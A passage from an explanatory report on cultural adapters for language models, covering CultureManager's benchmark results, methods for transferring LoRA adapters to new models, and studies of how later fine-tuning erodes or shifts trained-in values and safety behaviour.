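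The CultureManager evaluation used Llama 3.1 8B and two tasks, such as detecting hate speech or spam, for each of five cultures. The comparison prompt explained how anthropologists look at a culture from inside and outside. The figures are average F1 scores.

| Culture | No adaptation | Cultural prompt | CultureManager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 30.97 | 56.34 | 57.18 |
| Bengali | 48.18 | 49.33 | 51.53 |
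| Chinese | 29.96 | 27.63 | 49.57 |
| Spanish | 48.39 | 52.60 | 54.71 |
| Turkish | 44.14 | 57.42 | 61.69 |

CultureManager beat the prompt by about 6 points on average, but most of that gain came from Chinese, where the prompted model scored zero on detecting gender bias. In the other four cultures, the gains ranged from 0.8 to 4.3 points. The prompt did better on two of the ten tasks, detecting offensive Arabic and Spanish stereotypes. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, CultureManager's lead shrank to 0.4 points for Arabic but was 33 points for Bengali, largely because the prompted model again scored zero on one task.

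The router chose the right culture more than 95% of the time on most tasks and did worse on spam, which Zhang and colleagues think may contain fewer cultural clues. The test was fairly easy because the texts came from collections in different languages, so recognising the language would often be enough. Telling two Arabic-speaking communities apart would be harder. The router also identifies the culture of the text rather than that of the user, so it might well load no adapter for a Bengali speaker in London who writes in English about a tax form.

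Zhang and colleagues argue that separate adapters prevent cultures from interfering with one another. A single model trained on all their task examples did worse than separate adapters, but results for their survey-trained models were mixed. With CultureLLM's material, training on all five cultures together produced higher scores than separate training for Arabic, Bengali and Chinese, but lower scores for Spanish and Turkish. Interference may depend on how much the training tasks differ, as well as how much the cultures differ.

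### Moving an adapter to a new model

An adapter computes its correction, BAh, from the numbers h inside a particular model. If h has 4,096 numbers in the old model and 5,120 in the new one, the matrix A has the wrong shape to multiply it. Even if the sizes match, two separately trained models generally arrange information in h differently, so a correction that made one model more devout might do something unrelated in the other. An adapter may still partly work if the new version is a lightly retrained copy of the old one.

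Researchers have proposed several ways to transfer an adapter:

- *Cross-LoRA* (2025) uses no training data and no further training. It finds the main directions in both models' weight matrices, computes the closest match between them and translates the adapter accordingly.
- LoRA-X, as *GRAFT* (2026) describes it, restricts the adapter from the start to directions that software can later map onto a compatible model. A community would have to plan for this before training.
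- Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Trans-LoRA*, use the old model and its adapter as a teacher. Software generates new examples from a few originals and filters out unsuitable ones, and a fresh adapter on the new model learns to imitate the teacher's answers.
- *GRAFT* uses the old adapter as a starting point and trains it further on the new model, with data for the new task.

Wang and colleagues moved adapters within and between the Llama and Gemma families. They report that the transferred adapters did as well as the originals, and mostly better, on a wide variety of tasks. Their method is useful when a hosting company isn't allowed to keep a client's training data.

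There appears to be no published test of these methods on a community's values. Values could be harder to transfer than skills, because a new adapter that imitates the old one also learns its mistakes. Bielik's adapter, for example, moved the model further from half of the American groups outside its training data, and a faithful copy would do the same.

If the community still has its training material, training a new adapter may be simpler than converting the old one. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained each of their adapters in less than 14 minutes. However, their method worked for only one of two models, so the community would have to measure the shift again on each new model. A written prompt needs no conversion, but its effect also varies between model versions.

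### Whether later training wears values away

Training the underlying model doesn't change a community's adapter if the adapter is stored in a separate file, although it may no longer work properly with the new weights. But later training can change the values the adapter encodes if somebody has merged it into the model's weights or keeps training it on new material.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how quickly new training can undo earlier training in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of desirable behaviour, either positive film reviews or safe answers to questions. They then trained the models on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. A small number of opposing examples undid much of the earlier training, after which the decline slowed. The models trained on the largest number of desirable examples started with the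 best scores, but their scores fell fastest. In further tests, the initial drop was also faster in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

Ji and colleagues call this tendency to return to earlier behaviour "elasticity", and compare the model to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one. In their theory, the size of a dataset plays the part of stiffness:

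size of dataset × change in the model's fit to it ≈ the same for every dataset

Fit here is measured by the KL divergence between the model's distribution and the dataset's. If the pretraining text is 1,000 times as large as the community's material, a small disturbance should damage the model's fit to the community's material about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text. The theorem is for a model trained on all the data together, but real updates come one after another, so this ratio is only a rough guide to how much an update would erase.

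The experiments also used later data that directly contradicted the earlier training, which an ordinary update may not do. Milder data can still cause damage. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) notes that training a model on a user's own specialised data often weakens its safety training considerably. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that the examples most likely to make a model revert to its earlier behaviour are those whose answers differ most from what the model would have said. None of these studies tested a community's values.

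Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, came closer by tracking models' opinions through training. At many points during instruction tuning, they asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion and immigration. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Instruction tuning begins with training on example answers and usually continues with preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

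Training on example answers shifted the models' answers on value questions early and sometimes strongly, although neither dataset was designed to teach values. WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the smaller Llama's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and nearly all of the change came in the first 9% of training. Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. An update that adds general-purpose examples could therefore unintentionally change how a community's model answers questions on unrelated subjects.

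Bhatia and colleagues conclude that standard preference training afterwards changes opinions very little, because the better and worse answers in common datasets differ mainly in style. But in their own results, one of the three training methods, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 0.27, a larger increase than Alpaca had produced on immigration.

They also built preference data that paired an answer supporting a position with one opposing it. The smaller Llama already leaned toward supportive answers on immigration, and direct preference optimisation raised its support by 0.53 when those answers were preferred. When the opposing answers were preferred, the method moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. Another method, PPO, hardly changed the model's opinions in either direction because it penalises departures from the model's starting point. The developer's training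 method, as well as the new data, may therefore affect how much of a community's shift survives an update.

The study trained all of the models' weights and did not compare the models' opinions with any community's. It also did not test how much of a community's values, once added, would remain after an ordinary update. A community could test this itself by asking its model the same survey questions before and after each round of training, and it could go back to the earlier weights if the model's answers moved further from the community's.
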